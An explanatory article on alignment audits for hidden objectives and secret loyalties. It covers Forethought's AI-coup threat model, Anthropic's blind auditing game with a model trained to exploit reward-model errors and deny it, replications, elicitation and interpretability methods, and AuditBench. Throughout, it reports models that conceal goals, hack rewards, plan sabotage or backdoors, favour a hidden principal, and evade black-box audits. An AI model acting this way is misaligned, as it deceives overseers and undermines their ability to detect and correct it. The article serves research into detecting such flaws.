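# Alignment audits for hidden objectives and secret loyalties in AI models

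## The proposal to audit AI models for secret loyalties

An alignment audit investigates whether a trained AI model has goals that its developer did not intend, or goals that it conceals. It goes further than ordinary behavioural testing, in which developers give a model questions and requests, some of them hostile, and compare its answers with a model spec, a written account of how it should act. Good results show how the model acts on the inputs they tried, but not why it acts that way. The model may be well behaved, or somebody may have trained it to look well behaved under testing, and the test results can be identical in both cases.

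A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose when asked. A secret loyalty is a hidden objective that somebody has deliberately put into the model to advance the interests of one person, company or state, called the model's principal. The loyalty may affect everything the model does, or only what it does in certain circumstances, called its activation condition. Researchers cannot measure a detection method against loyalties that nobody has found, so they make their own test cases by training a known flaw into a model and checking whether the method detects it. A model with such a deliberate flaw is called a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

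What an audit can find depends heavily on what the auditor can access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. If the loyalty appears only when a user mentions a certain election, and the auditor never mentions it, she sees an ordinary assistant. White-box access also lets her read and change the model's internal computations. She might find that one person's name affects the model's choices in a way that no comparable name does, though a model that merely knows a great deal about a politician will also react to his name. Whoever taught the model its loyalty probably needed examples, and an auditor with access to the training data may be able to find them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger trained small models to favour one politician. Black-box methods struggled to detect the loyalty, while monitoring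 the training data could reveal it. Monitoring can still miss a loyalty, because models can also pick up traits from examples that look innocuous.

### Why Forethought expects secret loyalties

Forethought is a research organisation that works on large strategic questions about the arrival of very advanced AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar proposed auditing AI models for secret loyalties. They observe that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, officials can resign, and employees can talk to the press. An AI workforce that could replace these people would remove this check on power.

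The authors see the risk rising in three ways. Heads of state or generals could replace their personnel with AI systems that openly obey only them. The leaders of an AI company could build systems with secret loyalties. A handful of people could keep to themselves the AI that is best at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. These dangers can make one another worse. For example, a chief executive with sole use of the AI systems that are best at research could have them build a loyalty too subtle for anyone else's tools to detect. All three dangers presuppose AI far more capable than that of early 2025, able to outperform top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power. The danger from loyal systems also presupposes that governments and armies have deployed such systems.

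In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, Davidson said that secret loyalty in 10% of AI systems would be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds once everyone in the forces expects it to.

According to the report, the person most likely to give an AI model a secret loyalty is an executive at a leading AI company, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary might also manage it. In the spring of 2025, the report judged that doing this to a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was basic. The report predicts that the automation of AI research will change that. An executive who has replaced his engineers with obedient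 AI systems could order those systems to make the next generation of models loyal to him, with no human involved who could object. People with less access might try data poisoning, which means slipping harmful examples into a model's training data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) is a rough research note on how to prevent it.

Once loyal models are building their successors, their principal could tell them to pass on the loyalty, and this could repeat until a later model designs systems for the military. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a bolder version, taken from later work by Davidson, in which loyal models tamper with their own training pipelines to ensure that their successors inherit the loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect the later steps to be much easier than the first, because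 other models might notice and oppose the original tampering, whereas loyal models would help with the next round. Humans overseeing the work could still catch it.

Davidson was more doubtful about the last step in his AXRP interview. A general-purpose model will probably not fly the drones itself, so it would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems, keep them all under the same few people's control, and get the designs past military reviewers who already worry about foreign sabotage. He thought this might not be feasible.

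Auditors could look for a secret loyalty by testing a model on an enormous range of inputs, examining its internal activity, and searching its training data for the unusual methods that a loyalty might require. The authors do not claim that hiding a loyalty is inherently easier than finding one, but they worry that outside auditors may lack the tools to find it. These auditors would probably have weaker AI than the leading company, and the company may cite national security or intellectual property to deny them access to the model's internals or data.

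Secret loyalties most closely resemble deceptive alignment, in which a model develops its own goals during training and hides them. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible earlier because human accomplices can train the model on its developer's tests beforehand, while a deceptively aligned model has to work out how to pass them without help.

### What the authors want audited, and by whom

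Since a company may have trained a model to look compliant, Forethought wants auditors to have comprehensive access to the model's internals and training data. Ideally they would also get the code for the training algorithms and for generating the training data, a detailed history of changes to that code, and further logs. Hiding a loyalty well may require quite specific techniques, which auditors could spot far more easily with full details of the code and data. Detection methods were still new in April 2025, and Forethought called for more research that built on the blind auditing game Anthropic had just published. It also wanted the results shared with auditors.

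Under the proposal, independent third parties should conduct the audits to reduce conflicts of interest. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, the fallback is for its internal team to audit with greater access and external auditors with less.

The report proposes audits as one of several safeguards. Guardrails (training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, and reviewing the logs afterwards) should stop an untampered model from helping with a coup. Information security should prevent anyone, including the most senior insiders, from planting a loyalty. To achieve this, the report suggests that different teams control different stages of training, that several people review all the code, and that the company keep a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that later tampering can be detected. A red team would then test the whole system by trying to plant a loyalty under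 conditions as realistic as possible. The report also recommends that armies use AI from several independent projects, so that one compromised supplier cannot enable a coup, and that model specs forbid AI systems from helping anyone insert a secret loyalty.

### A wider definition

In 2026, Kwon and colleagues turned the concern into a research programme in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* gives a short version of their definition, under which a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this. The longer version specifies that operators, auditors, users and anyone else the model affects are unaware of the loyalty during regular operations.

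They classify loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth describes when the loyalty operates, which can range from only after a password or a single odd token to every interaction, with the model always looking for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth describes what the model then does. It may have one prepared action, such as inserting a particular vulnerability into code, or it may choose whatever it judges will serve the principal best. Many cases will fall between these extremes. For example, the models that Lamerton and Roger built respond to users with extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, and their only response is to encourage those users to act.

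This definition is broader than Forethought's in 2025. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expressly excluded "trojans", modifications that control a model's behaviour on a few rare inputs, and reserved the term secret loyalty for systems that serve their principal reliably and flexibly. By 2026 researchers could train loyalties that evade black-box audits into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so the 2025 report's remark that trained deception is "easy to discover" now needs qualification. But those loyalties are narrow, and it is an open question whether present methods can produce the broad kind that the coup scenarios require.

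The research agenda has five directions and includes answering that question. Researchers would build reproducible model organisms across the two dimensions, measure how well existing defences cope with them, and test which ways of planting a loyalty work. They would also look for ways to protect safety monitors, which an attacker might corrupt as well, and to find and remove a loyalty after training. The proposal recommends that developers treat training as a security problem, with no exemption for executives, and include tests for favour towards particular principals in their audits. It advises governments to buy from more than one vendor and to get evaluation tools from someone other than the maker of the system being evaluated.

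The agenda also draws on an incident involving Grok 4, a deployed model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 it emerged that the model consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour, said it was unintended, and attributed it to what the model knew about its own origins. If that is right, Grok 4 did not have a secret loyalty, because the definition requires intent and nobody had meant the model to defer to Musk. But an outsider who saw only the answers would have had trouble telling, since intent may not show in what a model says. Evidence of intent would have to come from training records and code, which is another argument for giving auditors access to them.

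Davidson separately accused Musk on AXRP of altering Grok's prompts, quite shamelessly, to make it promote political views he likes. Such open influence is a different problem from secret loyalties. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to handle overt loyalties, and they call for technical work on secret ones because these are designed to escape that scrutiny.

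### Objections and replies

The people best placed to plant a loyalty may also control the audit. Davidson said an ideal conspiracy would include both the team that shapes a model's goals and the team that is supposed to catch bad ones. It could even succeed without the testers, since colleagues who can read the testers' code can train the model to pass. He proposes isolating the teams from each other within the company. Forethought considers a project's audits of itself unreliable when that project has a large lead over all others, partly because the AI systems that carry them out might also have secret loyalties. The same concern applies to any audit that a developer hands to its own AI agents.

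A leader bent on power could also abolish the safeguards. The authors admit this, but answer that a leader can't remove some safeguards, such as terms in a government contract, and that others become harder to scrap once they are in place and cost little to run. They add that many leaders would only contemplate a coup if an easy opportunity arose. This seems a fair answer about opportunists, but it is much weaker against a determined chief executive who has already automated his workforce. Stopping him would depend mostly on outsiders. Davidson suggested to AXRP that two companies with separately trained models could have those models audit each other.

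He also proposed that companies deposit a copy of each model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, in a safe place. Better tests might then reveal, years later, a loyalty that today's tests miss, and a plotter would have to consider that risk. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that the deposited copy might not be the model in use. Comparing fingerprints would show whether the two match, provided the company really fingerprints the model it runs. A late discovery helps only if the coup has not already happened.

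Estimates of the danger are little better than guesses. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% but called the number "very made up". He explained it by imagining two uncertain steps at 40% each, which multiply to 16%, not 10%, and wondered whether he should go higher because a company and a president offer separate routes. Only part of the figure concerns secret loyalties. A president could publicly demand obedient AI systems and claim a legitimate reason, in which case an audit for hidden goals would find none. A company's leaders face a higher technical hurdle and the risk of exposure.

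Filan suggested, as a further deterrent, that a company able to give a model a secret loyalty should fear that the model has a secret aim of its own. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could check the model with tests it had kept out of training. He agreed that a company with this fear would hesitate to push its AI into the military.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives more weight to foreign states. Its author expects several of them to have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI systems take over AI research. But the post treats secret loyalties as easier to defend against than misaligned AI. There are few plausible principals, so it is feasible to check for loyalty to each. Loyalties at different companies are uncorrelated, so one company's models can check another's. An attacker would most likely tell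 an automated researcher to instill the loyalty, and that instruction should appear in the logs of conversations between people and AI. The logs are reliable evidence only if the attacker cannot delete or edit them, and a senior insider might be able to.

There is also a dispute over dual use. Building a model organism of a secret loyalty means building a secretly loyal model, and attackers can use published instructions as easily as defenders can. In response, one of the agenda's authors favoured building such models and publishing the research on them, but withholding how they were made. This author thought that defences must mature before real attacks arrive, and that artificial trials are the best available way to achieve this. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes a research event where Apart Research and Formation Research took a similar approach by giving participants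 ready-made model organisms.

Secrecy about methods is hard to reconcile with the agenda's own call for reproducible model organisms, and the same event had tracks for building new model organisms and for testing routes of attack. How much a published method would help an attacker probably depends on who the attacker is. An executive with an automated research staff would hardly need a paper about small open models, but someone who can only plant text on the public web might learn more from it. The refusal rule that Forethought wants in model specs would also, if read literally, stop an AI system from helping researchers build their test cases.

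Davidson wants more of this research. He described a series of contests in which an attacker gets some access, perhaps only to web pages that end up in the training data or perhaps to the training code itself, and a defender gets some means of inspection. The goal is to learn under which conditions the defender reliably wins, so that companies can set up their training to meet those conditions.

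## Anthropic's blind auditing game and its replication

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a small contest in which one group of researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams, who knew nothing about its training, tried to work out what was wrong with it. The objective was to give whatever answers the model had learned would score well with the system that grades AI models during training. Although this was not a loyalty to anyone, the auditors had much the same job as someone looking for a secret loyalty, because they had to explain odd behaviour in a model trained not to reveal the explanation.

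### The planted objective

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model, which has learned to imitate human judgement, scores the chatbot's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. Anthropic invented 52 such mistakes for its game. In one, reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) lists others, such as a preference for answers that give the atomic number of any chemical element they mention.

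Anthropic first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents that presented the 52 errors as real. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them, leaving out the other five. By default, the resulting model readily said that it wanted a high score, which would have made the audit too easy, so Anthropic also trained it never to admit the reasons for its behaviour. Part of this training taught the model that reward models penalise such admissions, which made concealment another way to score well.

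The evidence that the model had one objective rather than a collection of habits comes from the five errors it was not trained to exploit. According to Kocher and colleagues, one of these was that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. A habit of putting chocolate in recipes gives a model no reason to mention colours in Spanish. The only link between the two is the documents' claim that reward models favour both. Anthropic found that its model also exploited errors it had never practised, and inferred that the model did so to get a high score.

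A possible gap in this argument is that the documents alone might lead a model to imitate the behaviours they describe, with no goal behind it. A further test addresses this by putting a new preference in the prompt and attributing it either to reward models or to another source, such as an academic reviewer. A model that follows any stated preference would treat the two alike. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, report that the Haiku model's extra responsiveness to reward models grew by 11 percentage points over training. This is decent evidence of a general tendency to follow reward models' preferences, but it doesn't show that the tendency explains all 47 practised behaviours, since a model rewarded many times for adding chocolate could also add it out of habit.

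### The game and its result

The group that trained the model worked behind a strict information barrier. It gave all four teams the model and gave three of them a representative sample of the training data. The teams began with an open-ended investigation. Anthropic then told them one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to find its root cause and list any other bad behaviours with the same cause. A team succeeded only if it both identified that the model had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models and listed those errors.

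Three teams succeeded, and the team without the training data failed. The successful teams all found the very small part of the data that described the errors. They could then read the list there or ask the model for all its information about errors in reward models. The concealment training had apparently kept the model from revealing its objective, but not from stating the facts behind it.

The game gives some support to Forethought's demand that auditors see the training data. The tally alone is weak evidence, because if data made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without data. The winning teams' methods are more persuasive evidence, since all of them depended on the training documents. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams, and notes that there may be no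 small set of documents that fully explains a real flaw.

### Getting the model to talk

Auditors found many signs of the hidden objective in ordinary conversation. For example, the model put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, said vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour. Some auditors asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. That score is consistent with the hidden objective, but an auditor would need to know how an ordinary Haiku rates itself before treating it as strong evidence.

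Prefilling worked better. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so an auditor can write the start of its answer and let it finish. The auditors wrote the opening of a supposedly hidden planning note, which stopped partway through a reminder not to mention something. The model sometimes completed the sentence by naming reward models. Almost any model would name something to finish the sentence, so the useful information is which topic it named.

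In user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's side of the conversation. Chat software normally stops the model at the end of the assistant's turn. If the software lets it continue, the model generates a plausible next question from the user, using the same network and much of the same learned information. Anthropic had trained the model to conceal its hidden objective only when writing the assistant's turns. In one transcript, the model eventually generated a user question about the central feature of its own behaviour.

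A related method, third person sampling, gives the model a passage that describes an assistant behaving strangely and stops where the cause should come. In Anthropic's original study, user persona sampling revealed information about the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples and third person sampling in 11.4%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

A leak rate of 1.2% can still be useful because an auditor can easily draw many samples. If each sample leaks independently with probability p, the chance of at least one leak in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.012, 100 samples give about a 70% chance, and roughly 250 give 95%. At 11.4%, 25 samples are enough for 95%. The auditor must still recognise the leak, though she can expect only about one in 100 user-persona samples and doesn't know beforehand to look for mentions of reward models.

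Prompts like these can also work on models with a very different flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. Given the prompt "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued by describing a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. The auditor identified all five models correctly but didn't find this prompt during the game. Nobody had trained these saboteurs to conceal anything, so they were easier to audit than the Haiku model.

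### What the sparse autoencoder found

A model produces long lists of numbers at every token, which is a word or a piece of one. The individual entries, called neurons, rarely correspond to a concept a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild each list from a large stock of components, called features, using only a few at a time. To interpret a feature, a researcher reads the passages on which it is most active. If they all concern Paris, the feature probably has something to do with Paris.

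On the best-performing team, a single researcher used an SAE to find the incriminating training data in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model inputs such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the features that became active. One of these features was most active on training documents about errors in reward models.

The SAE might only have matched texts on the same subject, rather than extracting knowledge that the model was withholding, as it first appeared. The researcher's sentence and the planted documents were both about AI systems with unwanted behaviour. Anthropic tested this explanation with semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. Given the same sentence, semantic search found the documents just as well, so an auditor with the training data could have found them without looking inside the model.

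The omelette recipe shows the difference between searching the training data and examining the model's features. Suppose an auditor sees chocolate in an omelette recipe the model wrote and wants to know why. If she searches the training data using the recipe as her query, she gets more recipes. If she looks at the features active while the model writes the recipe, she finds some about errors in reward models among those about cooking. Anthropic then switched those features on and off and established that they were causing the model to add the chocolate. Search can show that a suspicious document exists, but not that it affected a particular answer.

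This is the better argument for SAEs, though the conditions were favourable. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Anthropic had trained its SAE on the planted documents, which made it more likely to form a feature for their subject. A developer can do this for its own models, but an outside auditor may have only a general-purpose SAE. Anthropic also ran the omelette test after the game, when it knew which features would be incriminating. It concludes that its work does not yet settle whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

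### The replication on Llama 3.3 70B

Outsiders could not examine the Haiku model. In December 2025 Sheshadri and colleagues published an open-weight version, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They used the same documents about the 52 errors, but replaced the later reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Here the better answer was the one that exploited more errors. They list 51 errors for this stage, 46 for training and five held out.

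Training with DPO raised the model's exploitation of both the practised and the held-out errors. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited the held-out errors less than it had after reading the documents alone. They suspect that their filter let through some answers that missed a chance to exploit a held-out error, and that the model learned to do the same. DPO would largely cancel out this effect because it learns from the difference between two answers.

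On the test with new preferences in the prompt, the Llama model did worse than Haiku. It favoured reward models over other sources only slightly more after training, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The evidence that the Llama model has a single general objective is therefore weaker, which matters because most later work uses the Llama version.

Its concealment is much stronger. The researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to devise conversations that would draw out a confession. These often succeeded before concealment training, but afterwards confessions fell to nearly zero over 100 runs, even when Claude could prefill the model's answers or had been given the secret. This is partly expected because the same procedure had supplied the conversations for the concealment training. The persona methods are a fairer test because the model had not been trained against them, and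 they also failed over 100 runs each. Before concealment training, a generated user had complained about needless decimal places and mentioned studies of the habit. Afterwards, the generated users asked questions such as what the assistant's purpose was.

If user persona sampling still worked 1.2% of the time, 100 runs would produce no leak about 30% of the time, so its failure is only weak evidence that the Llama model differs from the original. The failure of third person sampling is much stronger evidence. If that method still worked 11.4% of the time, the chance of no leak in 100 runs would be about six in a million, so the Llama model does seem to resist it better. The model's base and training both differ from the original's, so it is unclear which is responsible.

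Sheshadri and colleagues also tried a standard SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire that had never been trained on the planted documents. They added up each feature's activity at the start of the assistant's turn and examined the 20 with the highest totals. One of them, feature 30277, became active during four planted behaviours: quoting a country's population in brackets, using unnecessary decimals, recommending a film and urging the user to vote. It was also active on the planted documents, which suggests that training had connected the behaviours to the idea of reward-model errors.

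In the original Llama, though, the same feature is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and on text about machine learning. An auditor who looked up its usual meaning might think it harmless. The researchers already knew the answer when they picked out the feature, and they ran no auditing game, so they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team. The feature is a promising lead, but it lacks the on-and-off experiment that made the omelette case convincing.

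### Later work on the Llama model

The model's denials are hard to interpret. *Did you lie?* (2026) lists yes-or-no questions on which the replication denies having been trained to exploit errors in reward models. This is concealment only if the model has some access to the true answer. It may, because it attributed its habits to errors in reward models before concealment training, though it could have been repeating its training documents. Confessions from Llama are no more reliable, since in the same work the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B wrongly answered yes to three of 11 questions about deliberately underperforming on tests.

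Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, got around the model's denials by training an "honest persona" into a small set of extra weights. These weights stay off while the model answers, then turn on to review the answer. The best version flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited an error and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. Without the extra weights, the model never admitted to exploiting an error. An ordinary Llama model flagged 46.1% of the same exploiting answers, so nearly half were strange enough to catch without inside knowledge.

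The rest of the improvement probably draws on what the model learned from the documents. The training examples contained none of the planted errors, yet the reviews often named the exact error. A version with no training on reward exploitation or related subjects did about as well. However, the reviews judged single answers, half of them exploitative, and the reported figures come from the best of several review prompts. A blind auditor would first have to think of the right thing to ask about. Dietz and colleagues came closest to testing this when they switched on the persona in an empty conversation and told it to describe itself. It often listed errors it had learned to exploit, but they present these results as examples, not as a measured rate.

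Kocher and colleagues compared the Llama model with an earlier version that hadn't had the special training. They run both models on the same ordinary web text and, at each point, subtract the earlier model's score for every possible next token from the later model's. Tokens that repeatedly appear among the largest increases are clues to what the training was about. The auditor needs the earlier model and the full set of scores, but doesn't need access to the models' internals.

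The method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 errors, including "chocolate", "aluminum" and the programming language "Kotlin". Several forms of "AI" ranked near the top. Spanish or multilingual text also produced colour words, so the choice of text affects what an auditor finds. Kocher and colleagues already knew the errors when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who didn't would have an odd list of words and a hint that AI was involved, which is a good start but well short of the diagnosis that Anthropic's game required.

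### What four teams and one model cannot establish

Three of the four teams succeeded, but four attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often such audits would work. Even if the teams had been equally skilled and equipped, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would run from about 19% to 99%. They were not equally equipped, and they all examined the same model.

The game also didn't measure false alarms, because it included no innocent model and the auditors knew that something was wrong. Results from games with innocent models have been mixed. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor cleared both benign models, although some of the models' behaviour had raised suspicion. In another game, described by Kocher and colleagues, auditors had to find the two models in a group of five that were deliberately underperforming, and they classified only one of the five correctly. Black-box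 access was not enough to identify the underperforming models in that game, according to *AuditBench* (2026).

The planted flaw was also unusually visible. It affected recipes, code, poems and chemistry, and Anthropic gave every team one of the symptoms to start from. A secret loyalty with a narrow activation condition might give auditors no symptom to start from. A competent attacker would probably also not leave documents describing the plan in the training data.

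Researchers do not know how far results from planted flaws apply to flaws that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that the measured value of an auditing tool can vary a lot with how researchers trained the flaw into the model, and that the benefit may not carry over to behaviour nobody planted. Testing more models, with many more attempts, would reduce some of this uncertainty. That is hard to do with human teams, because an audit can take tens of researcher-hours and still fail. AI agents have since played the game too, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes.

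## Audits carried out by AI agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because after they learn what was wrong with the model, they can't start again with a different tool to see whether it would have helped. Human auditors also differ in skill, and there are too few experts to repeat the game often enough to measure a success rate reliably. Researchers can run an AI agent repeatedly from the same blank state, with and without a given tool, and compare the results. Agents might also speed up real audits.

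In July 2025 Anthropic had an investigator agent play the auditing game its human teams had played. The agent could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time under what Anthropic considered realistic conditions. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. For example, an agent that noticed the model recommending bottled water too often might spend the rest of its time on that habit without looking for its cause.

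Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Running several agents helps because separate agents can fixate on different things. If each attempt independently has a 13% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 43% with four attempts and 75% with ten. But pooling the findings also requires picking out the right answer from the wrong ones.

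These figures may overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic also used the game while developing the agent. The agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways that a person wouldn't, so their results are an imperfect guide to which tools would help human auditors. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were key to winning for the agents, as they were for the human teams.

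### AuditBench

A tool that works on one planted flaw may fail on another, so *AuditBench* provides 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering the user in nearly every conversation. Others depend on context. One model praises everything Anthropic researchers show it but gives other people ordinary feedback, and another, called Secret Loyalty, subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy.

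The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on synthetic documents about a fictional AI model that had it. They then discouraged confession by either training the model only on conversations without confessions or also showing it confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining these methods gave four versions of each behaviour.

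Before the second stage, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and the models trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. After training that included the bad examples, both rates fell to about 2% or lower.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It kept a log of its observations and a list of suspected behaviours, and ended each run with up to ten guesses. Another AI model judged whether any of the guesses matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, or 896 times per set.

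Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a developer who received such a report would have up to ten suspicions to check, most of them probably wrong. Every model in the benchmark also has something to find, so the agent never has to conclude that there is nothing, and its success rate doesn't measure false alarms. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* applied a stricter standard to prefilling, counting an audit as failed if the model named its principal but gave the wrong activation conditions.

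### Finding evidence and using it

With chat alone, the agent identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, scaffolded text completion, raised this to 58.0%. Honesty steering, which changes the audited model's internal activity to make its answers more honest, lowered the rate to 22.3%.

These figures come from a corrected version of the benchmark. The March 2026 announcement of *AuditBench* reported about 37% for chat alone. The researchers found that about 11% of the examples in one kind of concealment training had mistakenly taught models to write the user's next message. They fixed the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

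Scaffolded text completion drops the chat format, so the model continues a piece of text. A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied openings at a time, and the agent receives all the continuations. The tool works especially well on models that learned their behaviour from documents, probably because continuing a text resembles their training. The agent did no better with prefills it wrote itself than with chat alone, but it did substantially better when a helper wrote them.

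The researchers also examined each tool's output without the agent and found that some tools produced useful evidence but did not improve the agent's results. One reason is that agents underused them. An agent typically tried user persona sampling only five to ten times before going back to chat, even when instructed to use it often. When it used prefilling, it often wrote openings that the model would probably have produced anyway.

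Other tools misled the agent. Honesty steering adds a pattern to the audited model's internal activity. Researchers calculate this pattern by comparing honest and deceptive answers. Models steered this way often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent time investigating them. This is probably why the agent did worse with honesty steering than with no extra tool.

Relevant evidence doesn't help if the agent can't interpret it. One model writes code that passes the visible tests for an impossible programming problem, then presents it as a complete solution. A sparse autoencoder turned up a strong clue, features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. The researchers think more capable agents may narrow this gap between finding evidence and understanding it, and Haiku 4.5 leaves plenty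 of room for improvement.

Some tools did make a large difference. On one version of a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent never found the behaviour through chat alone. It succeeded in three of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder, in 14 with an activation oracle (a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words), and in all 16 with a scaffolded version of user persona sampling, in which a helper sets up varied conversations.

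User sampling also exposed the model that favours Anthropic researchers. The users it invented often claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated people from different AI companies. The agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and all 16 on another, whereas none of the white-box tools helped. This is encouraging for audits of secret loyalties, because user sampling might reveal a loyalty's activation condition in the same way, though this may be less likely if the model's training conversations never included the kind of user who activates the loyalty.

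How a model was trained had a large effect on how easy it was to audit. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from conversations and had been shown confessions as examples of what not to do. On these models, the extra tools often made the agent less successful. An attacker who knew this could train a model the same way, so the average success rate probably overstates how well agents would do against a competently planted loyalty.

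AuditBench never gives the agent the training data, which all the successful human teams relied on. Its results are therefore most relevant to an outside auditor who has the model's weights but not its data. A developer auditing its own model should be able to do better.

### The model that favours Russia

AuditBench's Secret Loyalty model is a mild example of the threat that worries Forethought. Its principal is Russia and its activation condition is a discussion of policy, but it only slants its answers. *AuditBench* reports that an agent using chat alone often fails to elicit this slant, so it never sees the behavior it is supposed to identify.

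Results for this model need particular care because the researchers also used it to develop the tools. They tested different designs on six behaviours, including Secret Loyalty, using only the versions with the weaker concealment training. The finished tools may therefore work better on this loyalty than on one the researchers had never seen.

A second difficulty is that the model may barely show its loyalty. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) checked 13 of the benchmark's smaller models, which are built on Qwen3-14B. Under criteria fixed in advance, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the ordinary Qwen model, with the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Six models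 failed, including Secret Loyalty.

AuditBench reported that its models displayed the planted behaviours, but it measured this by average scores. A model can score above an ordinary one on average and still show its behaviour on fewer than half of the relevant prompts. Kane and colleagues checked the 14-billion-parameter model, so their result doesn't establish that the loyalty is equally weak in the main Llama version. If it is, an agent's failure to find the loyalty would be partly due to how weakly the researchers planted it. A slight slant could still matter in a widely used model, but an auditor might have to compare many of its answers with those of an ordinary model to detect it.

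### Getting models to report their own behaviour

The AuditBench agent must infer the hidden behaviour from clues. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the model describe it directly. They trained hundreds of copies of one base model to have different known behaviours. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach this adapter to a new model built on the same base.

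The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool in the same comparison. Scaffolded text completion scored 58.0% on the corrected benchmark, so the size of the adapter's lead is uncertain. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

The adapter also revealed more than direct questions alone about the Llama model that exploits reward-model errors. The model's answers to 100 general questions revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. But the answers never mentioned trying to get a high score, so an auditor would have learned many of the model's habits but not the objective behind them.

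False alarms are a serious problem for this method. Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapter often attributes behaviours from its own training to models that don't have them, especially to the unmodified base model. AuditBench cannot penalise this properly because every model in it has a hidden behaviour. In an audit for secret loyalties, such an adapter might falsely report that a model is loyal to some principal, and the auditor would need other evidence to rule this out.

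*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested introspection adapters on seven hidden behaviours and a control, and found that success rates ranged from nearly perfect to zero depending on the behaviour. It proposes training a separate adapter for each audited model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. The auditor then relies less on a general adapter working on an unfamiliar model, but must have the fine-tuning data.

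Shenoy and colleagues' method may be useful when training data is hard to interpret. They trained nine models to answer encoded harmful requests, using examples that looked either harmless or unreadable. With the adapter, an automated procedure detected the missing refusals at least once in seven of the nine models, but without any mention of the encoding.

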